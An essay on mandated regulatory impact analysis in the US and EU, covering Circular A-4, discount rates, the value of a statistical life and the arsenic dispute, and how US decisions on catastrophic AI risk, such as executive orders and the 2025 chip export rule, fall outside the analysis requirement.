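# Required regulatory impact analysis as a way to expose the assumptions behind AI rules

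## What a mandated regulatory impact analysis is

A regulatory impact analysis is a study that a government agency publishes about a rule it wants to adopt. The agency describes the problem it wants to solve, the other ways to solve it, and what each option would cost and achieve, giving monetary values where it can. Leiserson's *Reforming regulation* traces the US requirement to prepare these analyses to the early 1980s. Since 2003, the European Commission has written similar documents, called impact assessments, for its larger proposals.

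The analysis informs the decision but does not settle it. People defend the requirement on two different grounds. The efficiency defence is that officials should adopt a rule because the analysis shows that its benefits exceed its costs. The transparency defence is that the requirement is worth having even when the totals are poorly estimated, because officials must write down their assumptions where others can challenge them.

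### The parts of the document

US agencies follow Circular A-4, the instructions on regulatory analysis from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office.

A regulatory impact analysis starts with the problem. President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which still governs the process, requires an agency to "identify the problem that it intends to address" and judge how serious it is. *OMB Guidance Needs More Humility* (Dudley 2023) defends this step, arguing that not every problem needs a government solution. The problem is usually a market failure, such as when a factory's smoke harms neighbours who have no part in its sales, or when buyers cannot tell a safe product from a dangerous one. In 2023 OMB proposed adding the mistakes people make in their own choices. Cordes, who reviewed that draft for OMB, replied in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted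 to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (2026) that regulators have biases too, and wanted agencies to state which benefits come from correcting ordinary market failures and which from overriding people's own judgement.

The next step is to set the baseline, a forecast of what would happen without the rule. The analysis measures every cost and benefit against it. Baselines are easy to get wrong because firms sometimes comply before a rule takes effect, and Congress may already have ordered part of what the agency is about to require. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, wants agencies to report such effects separately, since the agency's decision does not cause them.

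The agency then lists alternatives, such as a stricter or milder version, a label instead of a ban, a later start date, or no rule. Without the other possible rules, a reader learns only whether the chosen rule is better than doing nothing.

The analysis then estimates costs and benefits. Robinson suggests counting inputs, such as labour and equipment, as costs, and outcomes, such as fewer injuries, as benefits. Moving an item from one category to the other doesn't change the net figure, but it changes both totals and therefore any comparison of those totals between rules. Transfers, meaning payments from one person or body to another, count as neither, so the analysis can leave out the main effect a rule was meant to have. Leiserson gives the example of US Treasury measures against a tax avoidance strategy among large partnerships. Officials expected the measures to raise over $100 billion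 in a decade. When a later administration moved to reverse one part of them, its analysis reported only one economic effect, $163 million in lower compliance costs, because the tax revenue was a transfer.

Analysts use two numbers to convert harms and delays into money. One is the value of a statistical life, the money value given to small reductions in the risk of death that add up to one expected death avoided. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay $130 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13 million, and on average one fewer of them would die this year. The figure describes what people would pay for small reductions in risk and is not meant as the price of a named person's life.

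The discount rate is the yearly rate an analyst uses to convert future costs and benefits to present value. At a rate *r*, an amount *B* that arrives in *t* years has a present value of *B* / (1 + *r*)^*t*.

Agencies must also report how uncertain their estimates are. Under the 2003 version of the circular, ranges and sensitivity tests are enough for most rules, but a rule with effects above $1 billion a year needs a formal probability analysis. The agency describes in words any effects that can't be given a dollar value, such as a loss of privacy or dignity. If it can't put a number on the main benefit, it can use a break-even analysis to calculate how large that benefit would have to be to cover the costs.

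In practice, agencies fall well short of this. Robinson notes OMB's annual reports to Congress show that the analyses of many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and that some do not quantify benefits at all. She cannot tell how much of this is due to missing data, lack of time, weak enforcement by OMB or fear of undermining a policy the administration favours.

### An invented example

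For example, a rule might require a machine's makers to fit a safety device, which would cost them $200 million a year. Analysts expect the machines to kill 50 people a year without the rule, and they estimate that the device would prevent 40% of those deaths, or 20 a year. If each avoided death is valued at $13 million, the benefits are $260 million a year and the net benefit is $60 million a year.

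A reader who has these figures can change one and leave the rest alone:

| Assumption changed | Costs ($m) | Benefits ($m) | Net ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 260 | +60 |
| Value of a statistical life is $9 million | 200 | 180 | −20 |
| Deaths would fall to 35 a year anyway, so the rule avoids 14 | 200 | 182 | −18 |
| 30% of makers would fit the device anyway, so the rule avoids 14 | 140 | 182 | +42 |
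| Five of the 20 deaths are abroad and do not count | 200 | 195 | −5 |
| Benefits come ten years after the costs, discounted at 2% | 200 | 213 | +13 |
| The same delay, discounted at 3% | 200 | 193 | −7 |
| The same delay, discounted at 7% | 200 | 132 | −68 |
| A milder rule costs $80 million and avoids 15 deaths | 80 | 195 | +115 |

The rule covers its costs if it prevents at least 15.4 deaths a year, or if a statistical life is worth at least $10 million. Someone who refuses to put a dollar value on lives can still see that the rule costs $10 million for each death it prevents, and argue about that figure.

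Both changes to the baseline leave 14 deaths avoided, but they support opposite conclusions about the rule. If the hazard is shrinking for unrelated reasons, the makers still pay the full $200 million for a smaller benefit. If some makers would have fitted the device anyway, the rule is responsible for less of the benefit and less of the cost. An agency that publishes only "14 deaths avoided" hides which of these explains the figure, and the case for the rule depends on that.

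The agency's full proposal passes the test, but it costs $120 million more than the milder rule and saves five more people, a benefit worth $65 million at the agency's own valuation. A reader can point this out only if the agency listed the milder rule or the reader can estimate the cost of one independently. The 40% figure is even harder to check. Anyone can replace it with another number, but showing that it is wrong requires the engineering evidence behind it.

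### The US system

Executive Order 12866 requires agencies to send a "significant regulatory action" to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget, before publishing it. If an action qualifies only because it raises a novel legal or policy issue or conflicts with another agency's plans, the agency must provide just a short assessment of its likely costs and benefits. For the actions that officials call economically significant, the agency must provide a full analysis, including the underlying calculations and the feasible alternatives.

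OIRA's *Executive Order Submissions Under Review* (2026), its list of pending reviews for 8 September 2026, defines an economically significant action as one that has an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or that materially harms the economy, a sector of it, jobs, the environment, public health or certain other interests. "Effect" covers benefits and transfers as well as costs. The agency classifies the action first, and OIRA can overrule it.

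President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in April 2023, with an adjustment for economic growth every three years. ExecutiveGov's *Executive Order Seeks to Update Regulatory Review Process* quotes a blog post by Richard Revesz, then the head of OIRA, who explained that the change would focus the office's and the agencies' effort where it did the most good. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, and Ballotpedia's *Significant rule* records that this restored the $100 million threshold of 1993. A rule with an annual effect of $150 million, and no other ground for inclusion, would therefore have needed a full analysis in 2022 but not in 2024, and needs one again today. Inflation has more than halved the value of $100 million since 1993, so the requirement now covers rules much smaller in real terms than those Clinton's officials had in mind.

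For three decades the order left out the independent commissions, whose members the president could not freely dismiss. Executive Order 14215 of February 2025 ended that exception, apart from a carve-out for the Federal Reserve. OMB's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) requires the commissions to send their draft rules to OIRA before publication.

OIRA's staff read the draft and its analysis, circulate it to other departments and can send it back. In *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*, Graham and Noe (2026) argue that the office knows more about cost-benefit analysis than any single agency, keeps its career staff when presidents change, and can correct the "tunnel vision" of officials devoted to one mission. Both men worked there under President George W. Bush, and they admit this may bias them. OIRA also serves the president's priorities,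 so its review is a check on agencies from inside the same government.

The 1993 order gives OIRA up to 90 days for a review, with one possible 30-day extension. Since October 2025, OMB has presumed a limit of 28 days for a repeal that rests on a factual record and 14 days for a repeal of a rule the agency considers unlawful on its face, according to JD Supra's *OIRA Memo on Agency Deregulation*.

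The public can respond to a proposed rule through notice and comment, the procedure that the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires for most rules. The agency publishes the proposal, normally with its draft analysis, and anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. When it issues the final rule, the agency must answer the significant comments, and it revises the analysis to match. Clinton's order also requires the agency, once the rule is out, to release the analysis it gave OIRA and identify the substantive changes made to the draft during the review. Notice and comment has exceptions, and OMB relied on them in the same October 2025 memorandum when it told agencies to skip the procedure in repealing "facially unlawful" rules, as The National Law Review reports. When an agency skips the procedure, outsiders see its reasoning only after the decision.

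Nobody can sue an agency for violating Executive Order 12866, because the order creates no enforceable rights. Challengers sue instead under the Administrative Procedure Act or the relevant statute, and Graham and Noe read the recent cases as requiring increasing attention to costs and benefits. Some departments also set their own requirements. In April 2026, the Department of Transportation adopted a regulation requiring each of its rulemakings to include either a cost-benefit analysis or a reasoned explanation of why none is warranted, according to The National Law Review's *DOT Issues Final Rule to Reinstate and Expand Agency Enforcement*.

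### Circular A-4 and its versions

OMB issued the first Circular A-4 on 17 September 2003. It told agencies to calculate results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%, to focus on costs and benefits to people in the United States, and to report effects abroad separately. That version remained in effect for twenty years. In April 2023 OMB published a draft replacement, which drew 4,492 comments. Robinson cites a count in which only 185 were both unique and substantive.

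The final revision came in November 2023. OMB lowered the discount rate to 2%, gave guidance on how to analyse the distribution of a rule's effects, and explained when an agency may count effects outside the country, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. There were serious arguments for and against each change. Cordes, who agreed that the 2003 text needed updating, reviewed them when the draft rate was still 1.7%.

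He accepted that 7% was too high. But he thought 1.7% was falsely precise, and it drew on years in which the Federal Reserve had deliberately held interest rates down. He preferred about 3%, with tests at 2% and at 4 or 5%. The Ramsey approach derives the rate from ethics and growth instead of from markets. It takes the rate at which people prefer the present for its own sake, then adds a number for how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, multiplied by expected growth. Cordes notes that the British government uses 1.5% + (1.0 × 2.0%) = 3.5%. Each part of that sum is an assumption that someone could dispute.

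Cordes thought Americans would pay something to spare foreigners harm, though probably less than a dollar for each dollar of benefit. He suggested that agencies show the domestic and global figures separately and treat the full global total as an upper bound.

Cordes liked distributional weights least. A weighted analysis counts a dollar for more when it goes to a poor household than to a rich one. Economists have long defended this by arguing that the poor household gains more from the dollar. Cordes answered that this premise rests more on what seems reasonable than on evidence, and that weighting blends efficiency and fairness into a single number. He wanted agencies to publish the unweighted result and describe alongside it who gains and who pays. This is a strong point for anyone who values the analysis as a disclosure, since a reader who sees only the weighted total cannot remove the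 weights.

The revision applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024 and to most final rules only from 1 January 2025, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023). On 31 January 2025 President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text, which OMB did in a memorandum dated 12 February 2025. OMB's list of memoranda, which runs to 24 June 2026, shows no later one on Circular A-4, so the 2003 text seems to be in force in late 2026. The discount rate is the first thing to check when comparing the analysis of a rule proposed in mid-2024 with one from 2026. In the invented example, with a ten-year delay, the move from 2% back to 3% is enough to turn the rule's net benefit into a net cost.

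### The EU system

In the EU, the comparable document usually concerns a bill. The European Commission has a near-exclusive right to propose EU legislation, which the Parliament and the Council, where member states' governments are represented, then amend and adopt. The Commission's better regulation rules, restated in its November 2021 guidelines, require an impact assessment when an initiative is likely to have significant economic, social or environmental effects and the Commission has a real choice of policy, but they set no threshold in euros for those effects.

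The assessment covers a fixed set of questions: what the problem is, why the EU rather than the member states should act, what the aim is, what the options are, what effects each would have and on whom, how the options compare, and how officials will later check the results. Analysts may compare the options by scoring them against several criteria instead of reducing everything to one net figure, so a European assessment often contains fewer numbers that readers could replace with their own than an American one.

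The Regulatory Scrutiny Board examines the draft assessment. The Commission set up this internal body in 2015 to replace an earlier board of its own officials, and recruits some of the members from outside. The Board's opinion can be positive, positive with reservations, or negative. After a negative opinion, the department has to revise and resubmit the assessment. A second negative opinion normally stops the proposal, unless the Commission's political leadership decides to go ahead. The Board has also issued opinions on the EU's AI legislation.

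The timing differs from the American procedure, which affects anyone who wants to contest an assumption. The Commission consults the public while it is still working on the options, then publishes the finished assessment and the Board's opinion together with the proposal it has adopted. Critics can still write to the Commission at that point, but the Parliament and the Council now make the decision. Those two bodies can rewrite a bill heavily, and in a 2016 agreement they undertook to assess their own substantial amendments only when they consider it appropriate and necessary. The Commission can also skip an assessment in urgent cases.

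### Assessments that AI laws require of companies

The assessments that AI laws require have similar names but are a different duty from regulatory impact analysis. Under the EU's AI Act, certain organisations that use high-risk AI systems, including public bodies and banks that score borrowers, must assess the impact on fundamental rights before first using them. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks. California's privacy regulations require businesses to write a risk assessment before they use automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as hiring.

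In all of these, a company or a public body examines one system and asks whom it might harm and how to prevent that. The organisation takes the law as given, and the results go mainly into its own files or to a regulator. In a regulatory impact analysis, the government examines its own rule and asks whether to adopt it. If a regulator proposes to make thousands of businesses write risk assessments, its impact analysis should count the hours they will spend writing them as a cost and the expected reduction in harm as a benefit.

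## The argument that required analysis makes regulators' assumptions public

The transparency defence starts from the point that a regulator who declines to estimate a rule's effects still has to decide whether to adopt it, and that decision implies an estimate. An official who adopts a rule costing $200 million, while insisting that nobody can value its benefits, acts as if they are worth at least $200 million. Dropping the rule because of its cost implies that they are worth less. The law professor Eric Posner asks what agencies that won't report a money value for benefits are doing, if not cost-benefit analysis.

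In January 2001 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 micrograms per litre. According to Sinden's *Cass Sunstein's Cost-Benefit Lite*, a 2004 review of two books by the law professor Cass Sunstein, the agency put the costs at $210 million and the benefits at $140 million to $198 million. It justified the shortfall by pointing to other cancers that it had reason to expect but lacked the data to count. In adopting the limit, the agency acted as if avoiding those illnesses was worth at least $12 million, or at least $70 million if its lower estimate was right, though its officials may never have written down either number.

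This kind of inference gives only a bound, and it shows what officials believe only if they were free to weigh costs. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that parts of the Clean Air Act bar the EPA from considering costs. An official who sets a strict standard under those provisions is following Congress, whose members may have made a trade-off or refused to make one.

In *Disinfecting Cost-Benefit Analysis of Hidden Value-Laden Constraints*, Finkel (2016) argues that every cost-benefit analysis contains value judgements, whether open or concealed. For example, an analyst who claims not to treat people differently by income gives the same weight to a cost that takes a small fraction of one person's wealth as to a cost that takes half of another's.

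### The four premises

If officials rely on estimates either way, the argument runs, other people should be able to see them. That supports a legal requirement only if four things are true:

1. The duty covers the decisions that matter.
2. An agency under the duty states the assumptions that drove its choice.
3. Outsiders can challenge those assumptions, and do.
4. The challenges correct decisions, or at least expose errors.

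The argument needs all four. If an important decision falls outside the duty, it doesn't matter how candid agencies are about the rest.

An analysis requirement can leave gaps in coverage even when its legal definition looks broad. Posner, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Solution to a Principal-Agent Problem*, notes that a president who rejects bad proposals based on their analyses learns nothing about good rules that no agency proposed. He adds that a hard-headed political theorist would expect a president to enforce the requirement mainly against agencies that do little for the president's supporters.

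Disclosure fails if an agency publishes assumptions other than the ones that mattered, or holds back part of the study. Sinden describes how the US Fish and Wildlife Service released an analysis of protecting 18,000 miles of streams for a threatened fish. The public version put the costs at $230 million to $300 million. The Service had removed 55 pages in which its consultant estimated benefits of $215 million. It said those findings were unreliable. Under the transparency argument, their unreliability was a reason to publish the pages with a warning, so that other people could check them.

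The premise about outsiders is that they both can and will challenge an assumption. To do so, they need the data and someone who can follow the calculation, and they have to care enough about the result to spend the time.

In the strong form of correction, someone exposes an error and the agency, a court or the legislature changes the rule. In the weak form, the error becomes known but the rule stays the same. Officials who expect scrutiny may also fix their mistakes before they publish. The requirement has then worked, but outsiders see no error to challenge, so it is hard to test whether disclosure leads to correction. A lack of challenges could mean either that the agency's analysts are careful or that critics aren't reading their work.

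### Who has made the argument

In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Sunstein finds the psychological case for cost-benefit analysis more convincing than the usual economic one. People judge risks by rules of thumb and become alarmed when others are, and they often see the benefits of a precaution but overlook its costs. An analysis that lists both corrects for this. In *Accounting for the Human Cost* (2022), he also describes cost-benefit analysis as a corrective to lobbying and ideology.

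None of that requires publication, since an official could read the analysis in private and think more clearly. Publication became important to Sunstein's argument when he studied the arsenic rule and found that the evidence supported an enormous range of benefit estimates. In a passage from *Risk and Reason* (2002) that Sinden quotes, he accepted that the decision had to rest on values but said that "the values should be identified as such" so that people can see the government's reasons.

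Posner argues that required analysis helps a president control agencies. A president wants agencies to pursue the president's aims, but can't observe how carefully they work without repeating their studies. Agency staff may care more about their own mission, or about jobs in the industry they regulate, and they can blame chance when a rule turns out badly. If the president makes the agency submit figures and combine them by a simple formula, a trained employee in the president's office can check the sources and redo the calculation. *Benefit-Cost Analysis as a Check on Administrative Discretion* (2018) makes a similar case, treating the analysis as a test of whether an agency can show that it is acting in the public interest.

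Posner's main argument, in which the president can reject a rule that fails the test, is closer to the efficiency defence. A footnote in his essay describes a weaker arrangement in which agencies must produce the analysis but don't have to follow it, and politicians and courts use it as a report. This is almost exactly the transparency defence. He also considers Congress and the public as possible overseers. He thinks the public ought to like the requirement because it makes it easier to judge the politicians who appoint agency heads, but observes that most people seem suspicious of it.

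Supporters of regulation have their own reasons to take part. Revesz, the former head of OIRA, argues that progressives should be friendlier to cost-benefit analysis, which he considers neither inherently for nor against regulation. Graham and Noe agree, but they dispute his account of the method's history, which plays down President Reagan's role. Revesz and Michael Livermore had already urged environmentalists to use the method instead of boycotting it in their 2008 book *Retaking Rationality*. Their advice matters for the premise about outsiders because, if groups that want strict rules refuse on principle to produce or criticise such analyses, only groups that want looser rules will contest the assumptions.

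In *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, Dudley (2025), another former head of OIRA, accepts that officials must consider the law, politics and who bears the burden as well as the analysis. She wants OMB's guidance to require openness about the assumptions behind uncertain estimates. But she most wants officials to publish how efficient each option is, so her position draws on both defences.

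Dudley opposed much of the 2023 revision of Circular A-4 because she thought OMB had designed parts of it to steer results towards the administration's preferences. Her worry is a good reason not to accept a slanted method just because the agency publishes it, as a strict version of the transparency defence would allow. Readers will struggle to compare rules if they first have to undo each administration's conventions, and Dudley warns that regulatory analysis may not last if people come to see it as partisan.

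### How it differs from the efficiency defence

An agency could publish an analysis that has worthless totals but lists every assumption and shows how each one affects the result. This analysis fails under the efficiency defence, because an official who follows the totals may easily choose the wrong rule, but it succeeds under the transparency defence, because readers can find the weak assumptions and argue about them. An agency that calculates the net benefit correctly but keeps its workings secret meets the efficiency standard and fails the transparency one.

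The dispute over arsenic came close to the first situation. The economists Jason Burnett and Robert Hahn reworked the EPA's figures and estimated benefits of only $23 million. Sunstein then examined both sets of calculations.

| | EPA | Burnett and Hahn | Sunstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate for later deaths | None | 7% | 2% or 3% might be reasonable |
| Cancers without usable data | Left unquantified | Doubled the estimate of lives saved | Thought the doubling seemed arbitrary |
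| Benefits | $140–198 million | $23 million | $13 million to $3.4 billion |

*The Arithmetic of Arsenic* (Sunstein 2002) estimates that the EPA's proposed arsenic rule would save between 0 and 112 lives, with benefits of $0 to $560 million. With costs at $210 million, that range supports almost any conclusion about the rule, and Sunstein doesn't settle on a single range.

The individual steps are more useful than the totals because readers can examine them without accepting anyone's total. Burnett and Hahn's 7% discount rate alone cut the value of each life saved from $6.1 million to $1.1 million. That implies a death avoided about 25 years from now, since 6.1 / 1.07^25 is roughly 1.1. A reader who prefers Sunstein's rates can redo the step and get about $2.9 million at 3% or $3.7 million at 2%. A toxicologist can ask whether 25 years is a realistic delay between drinking the water and dying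 of cancer.

Sinden thinks such wide ranges defeat the transparency defence as well as the efficiency defence. She grants that, in general, any attempt to analyse a rule's consequences should add to transparency. But when the totals don't settle the matter, officials have to choose on the basis of values, and she considers numbers a particularly bad way to communicate values. Uncertain totals are therefore enough to damage the efficiency defence, but they threaten the transparency defence only if she is right that numbers communicate values badly.

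She also identifies a drawback of making rules easy to challenge. If both sides can always find a reasonable objection, disputes drag on while the old rule stays in force, which favours whoever prefers it. The EPA suspended the arsenic limit two months after issuing it and reinstated the same limit seven months later. Sunstein accepts that lawyers could easily attack such a rule and concludes that judges should defer to agencies when the science is uncertain. That would limit the delay but make it harder for outsiders to correct a decision in court.

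### The objection to pricing lives

The economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling reject cost-benefit analysis altogether. *Your Money or Your Life*, in The New Republic, reports that they consider it a pseudo-science that blinds people to the values at stake. In their view, human lives are priceless, and it is wrong to treat deaths as mere costs.

On one version of the objection, lives and money are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit can rank amounts of one against amounts of the other without leaving out what matters about them. The EPA's $6.1 million figure, for example, came from studies of the extra pay that workers accept for dangerous jobs. Those workers were poorer than average and had arguably chosen their risk, while people who drink contaminated tap water have usually neither chosen their risk nor bargained over it. A better survey might fix those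 faults, but it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks that the price of a risk is the wrong thing to measure.

Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis* that people are worse off when others violate moral values they care about, and that agencies should quantify these losses rather than ignore them because they are hard to measure. Someone who believes that moral values and money can't be compared on a single scale can reply that the amount people would pay to stop a wrong depends on how upset they are and how much money they have, and is a poor measure of how wrong it is.

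*Regulatory tool*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a more practical answer from Posner and another law professor, Matthew Adler. They argue that even the most ardent moralist can't easily decide on moral grounds alone which pollutant to control and by how much. This seems right, but it shows that officials need quantities, which they could have without prices.

Incommensurability is a serious problem for the efficiency defence, which has to show on a single scale that benefits exceed costs. Another serious problem, which Posner admits, is that if an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, a rule can pass the cost-benefit test and still lower total wellbeing when its winners are much richer than its losers. The transparency defence doesn't depend on solving either problem, since readers can ignore the price of a life and use the other figures.

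Publishing the dollar value an agency places on a life can help even people who object to that value. In an early evaluation of its Clear Skies Initiative, the EPA under President George W. Bush valued a life at $3.7 million, but at $2.3 million for people over 70. The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes cost-benefit analysis, says public opposition made the administration back down from valuing older people's lives less. The group cites the episode as evidence against the method, but it better supports the transparency defence, because opponents could see the lower value in writing. If the agency had expressed its concern for older people only in words, it could have given their lives less weight without anyone noticing.

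Part of Ackerman and Heinzerling's complaint does apply to disclosure. If seeing a price makes readers care less about the deaths it represents, publishing that price does some harm even if the analysis clearly shows how it was calculated.

### The objection that numbers hide judgements

Sinden makes the most direct argument against the transparency defence. She argues that figures seem scientifically accurate no matter how many caveats accompany them, and that people without technical training often accept them on faith. She cites Ackerman and Heinzerling's observation that people publicly discussing the arsenic rule mentioned the EPA's totals but forgot the illnesses that had not been quantified.

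Analysts also have an incentive to make estimates look firmer than they are, because their job is to produce figures that officials can compare. The EPA valued a life at $6.1 million by averaging more than two dozen studies, whose results ranged from $0.7 million to $16.3 million. It valued a non-fatal cancer at $607,000 based on a shopping mall survey about chronic bronchitis. Few people who read that the benefits were $140 million to $198 million would have guessed how the agency arrived at either value.

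Robinson, who has produced these analyses for decades, says they are usually dense and hard to follow, even for people with long experience writing them. She recommends templates, technical editors and training in clear writing. These would make the analyses easier to read, but they wouldn't change the incentive to narrow the range.

One reply is that lay readers don't have to do the checking. Posner's overseer is a president with trained staff, and newspapers, companies and campaign groups can hire economists or quote them. Sinden's evidence partly supports this. She concedes that Sunstein's critique exposed the hidden choices, and her footnote on the spread of the value-of-life studies cites the EPA's own economic analysis among its sources. Specialists found the information in an agency document that few citizens would open.

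This saves the argument but weakens it, because an assumption that only an economist can find is public in a narrower sense than the defence suggests. The premise about outsiders then depends on who employs economists. Sinden expects companies to have the advantage, since they can afford the experts with the best credentials. Her objection is weaker against Posner's version, in which the president's own staff do the checking, than against the version that promises to inform citizens.

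Some judgements don't appear in the totals. The arsenic limit cost the average family less than $30 a year, but families in some small rural communities faced bills of up to $325. Much of the opposition seems to have come from that difference, which can't be seen in a national total. Sunstein, like Cordes, wants agencies to report the winners and losers alongside the total, especially whether poor people mostly gain or lose.

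### Whether written reasons would do as well

An agency could make its assumptions public by simply explaining, in ordinary language, what problem it saw, what evidence persuaded it and why it rejected the other options. American agencies already have to answer significant comments on their proposals, so it is unclear how much a regulatory impact analysis adds. Sinden points out that Congress has often preferred tests that don't put prices on everything, such as requiring whatever level of pollution control is feasible, or weighing costs and benefits in words.

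Posner replies that outsiders can't verify qualitative reasons. If an agency writes that a rule will greatly reduce deaths at a reasonable cost, almost no evidence could prove it wrong. If it writes that the rule will prevent 20 deaths a year and cost $200 million, an engineer can dispute the first number and an accountant can dispute the second. This is a good argument for publishing numbers, but neither of these is a price on a life. An agency could disclose most of what a critic needs by publishing both numbers with their sources and explaining in words why it thought preventing the deaths was worth the money, without putting a dollar value on a life.

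Putting a price on a harm also lets people compare one decision with another. An official who describes harms only in words can give the same harm different weights in two rules without contradicting anything on paper. Sinden reports that some federal agencies have valued a statistical life at as little as $1.5 million, a quarter of the EPA's figure, and critics could notice the gap only because the agencies had stated their values. Posner proposes that courts check whether assumptions about discount rates and the value of life are consistent across rules and within a reasonable range.

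He also recognises a danger in relying on what people can count. Universities that organise themselves around a magazine's rankings may teach worse, and an agency that earns approval for its figures may neglect benefits it can't quantify. Letting officials add something for those benefits would help, but it would also let them pursue their own preferences, which the president was trying to prevent. On transparency grounds alone, the case for making agencies publish their quantities, sources and workings is stronger than the case for making them publish a net total in dollars.

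## Which US decisions on catastrophic AI risk fall outside the requirement

Required impact analysis can expose the assumptions behind AI rules only if the requirement covers the decisions that matter. In the United States, most decisions about severe AI risk fall outside it. Since 2023, presidents, the Commerce Department and state legislatures have made the main decisions, usually in a legal form that doesn't require a full analysis.

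Executive Order 12866 covers regulations, which it defines as generally applicable statements that a federal agency issues and intends to have the force of law. It does not cover a president's decisions, because a president is not an agency; a letter to one company, because it does not apply generally; or a voluntary agreement, because it has no legal force. No regulatory impact analysis is known to have accompanied any of the decisions below.

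| Decision | Legal form | Did it need a full analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 on AI safety, October 2023 | Presidential order | No |
| Revocation of that order, January 2025 | Presidential order | No |
| Export limits on AI chips and models, January 2025 | Agency rule | Only if officials classed it as economically significant |
| Decision not to enforce those limits, May 2025 | Press release | No, on Commerce's view that it was not a final action |
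| Order against state AI laws, December 2025 | Presidential order | No |
| Suspension of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Directive to one company | No |
| White House accord with six companies, September 2026 | Voluntary agreement | No |
| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 | State statutes | No |

### Presidential orders

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and the results of safety tests. They had to report models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Biden's staff did not have to publish any estimate of what the reports would cost or what harm they might prevent.

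An executive order often tells an agency to write a rule, and the agency may then have to analyse that rule, as with the reporting rule Commerce proposed in 2024. But by then the president has already made the main choice. Biden's order also applied a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations immediately, until Commerce set its own.

Other officials then reused the threshold of 10^26 operations in the January 2025 export rule and in California's SB 53. The choice was open to argument, since the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. A threshold first set in an exempt document can become standard before anyone has to defend it in a regulatory impact analysis.

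President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, in a document that cancelled dozens of others. Three days later he issued a new order that described earlier AI policies as barriers to American innovation. Neither president published an estimate that would help a reader judge whether the reports had reduced the risk of a disaster, in which case the revocation gave up that protection, or had cost companies money for no benefit.

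In December 2025 Trump ordered the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome. His case relied on a baseline in which companies would face a costly patchwork of state rules. A regulatory impact analysis would have had to estimate both those costs and the harm that the state laws prevent.

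The same order asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Ten months earlier, Executive Order 14215 had brought the commission and other independent regulators under OIRA review, so the commission would have to send OIRA the draft of any significant AI disclosure rule.

Executive Order 14215 closed a real gap by extending the duty to the Federal Trade Commission and the financial regulators, which could also write important rules on AI. But it did not change the definition of a regulation, and the duty still does not apply to a president, a state legislature or an agency when it writes to a single company.

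### The export rule of January 2025

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion came closest to triggering a full analysis. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, published it on 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office.

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. BIS would presume approval for exports to 18 allies and partners, and denial for exports to China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Most other countries had a cap of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further applications.

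BIS also put the first controls on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. These covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, except those whose weights were already public or that were less capable than the best public model. The rule addressed catastrophic risk as well as trade. The bureau argued that someone who obtained the weights of an advanced model might get step-by-step instructions for making chemical or biological weapons, or build AI agents to carry out cyberattacks.

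Executive Order 12866 exempts rules on military and foreign affairs, but not those on imports and exports of non-defence goods, so it covered the rule on commercial chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted this and recorded that officials had designated the rule a "significant regulatory action". That designation was enough to send the rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), but BIS needed a full analysis only if the rule was also economically significant, for which the threshold was then $200 million a year.

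BIS did not state in the rule whether the rule met that test. The Federal Register's record (BIS, 2025) lists the planned repeal as "Other Significant", a category for rules that officials do not consider economically significant. Both imposing worldwide limits on AI chips and lifting them seem unlikely to have such small effects. A rule with a security purpose can still be in the top category. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, treats another BIS rule from the period, on the security of technology supply chains, as a major rule in one of its reports.

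The bureau's section on rulemaking requirements is under a page long. The bureau first acknowledges that agencies must assess the costs and benefits of the available alternatives and choose the one with the highest net benefits. It then gives the rule's "significant" designation. The section contains no estimate of costs or benefits and no comparison of alternatives.

The only figures concern paperwork. BIS expected 800 more submissions and estimated that a licence application takes 29.6 minutes. If all 800 were licence applications, they would take about 395 hours. That total excludes the chips American companies would no longer sell, the data centres other countries would not build, and any business buyers would take to foreign suppliers.

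BIS explained that it had not asked for comments in advance because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export rules from notice and comment. The exemption also meant that BIS did not have to study the rule's effect on small businesses, since agencies must do so only when the law requires them to propose a rule first. BIS noted that it had not prepared one.

The bureau did take comments after adopting the rule. The rule took effect on 13 January, and the bureau scheduled a public briefing for 15 January (BIS, 2025). By mid-May the docket contained 67 comments and no supporting documents. BIS and OMB still had to release the documents they exchanged during the review, according to EPA's *Summary of Executive Order 12866*.

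Industry executives had already told reporters that the framework would derail AI progress, according to MeriTalk. In *The Parting Blow*, the law firm ArentFox Schiff objected more specifically that giving India and the Solomon Islands the same allocation looked like a compliance nightmare for everyone, including BIS.

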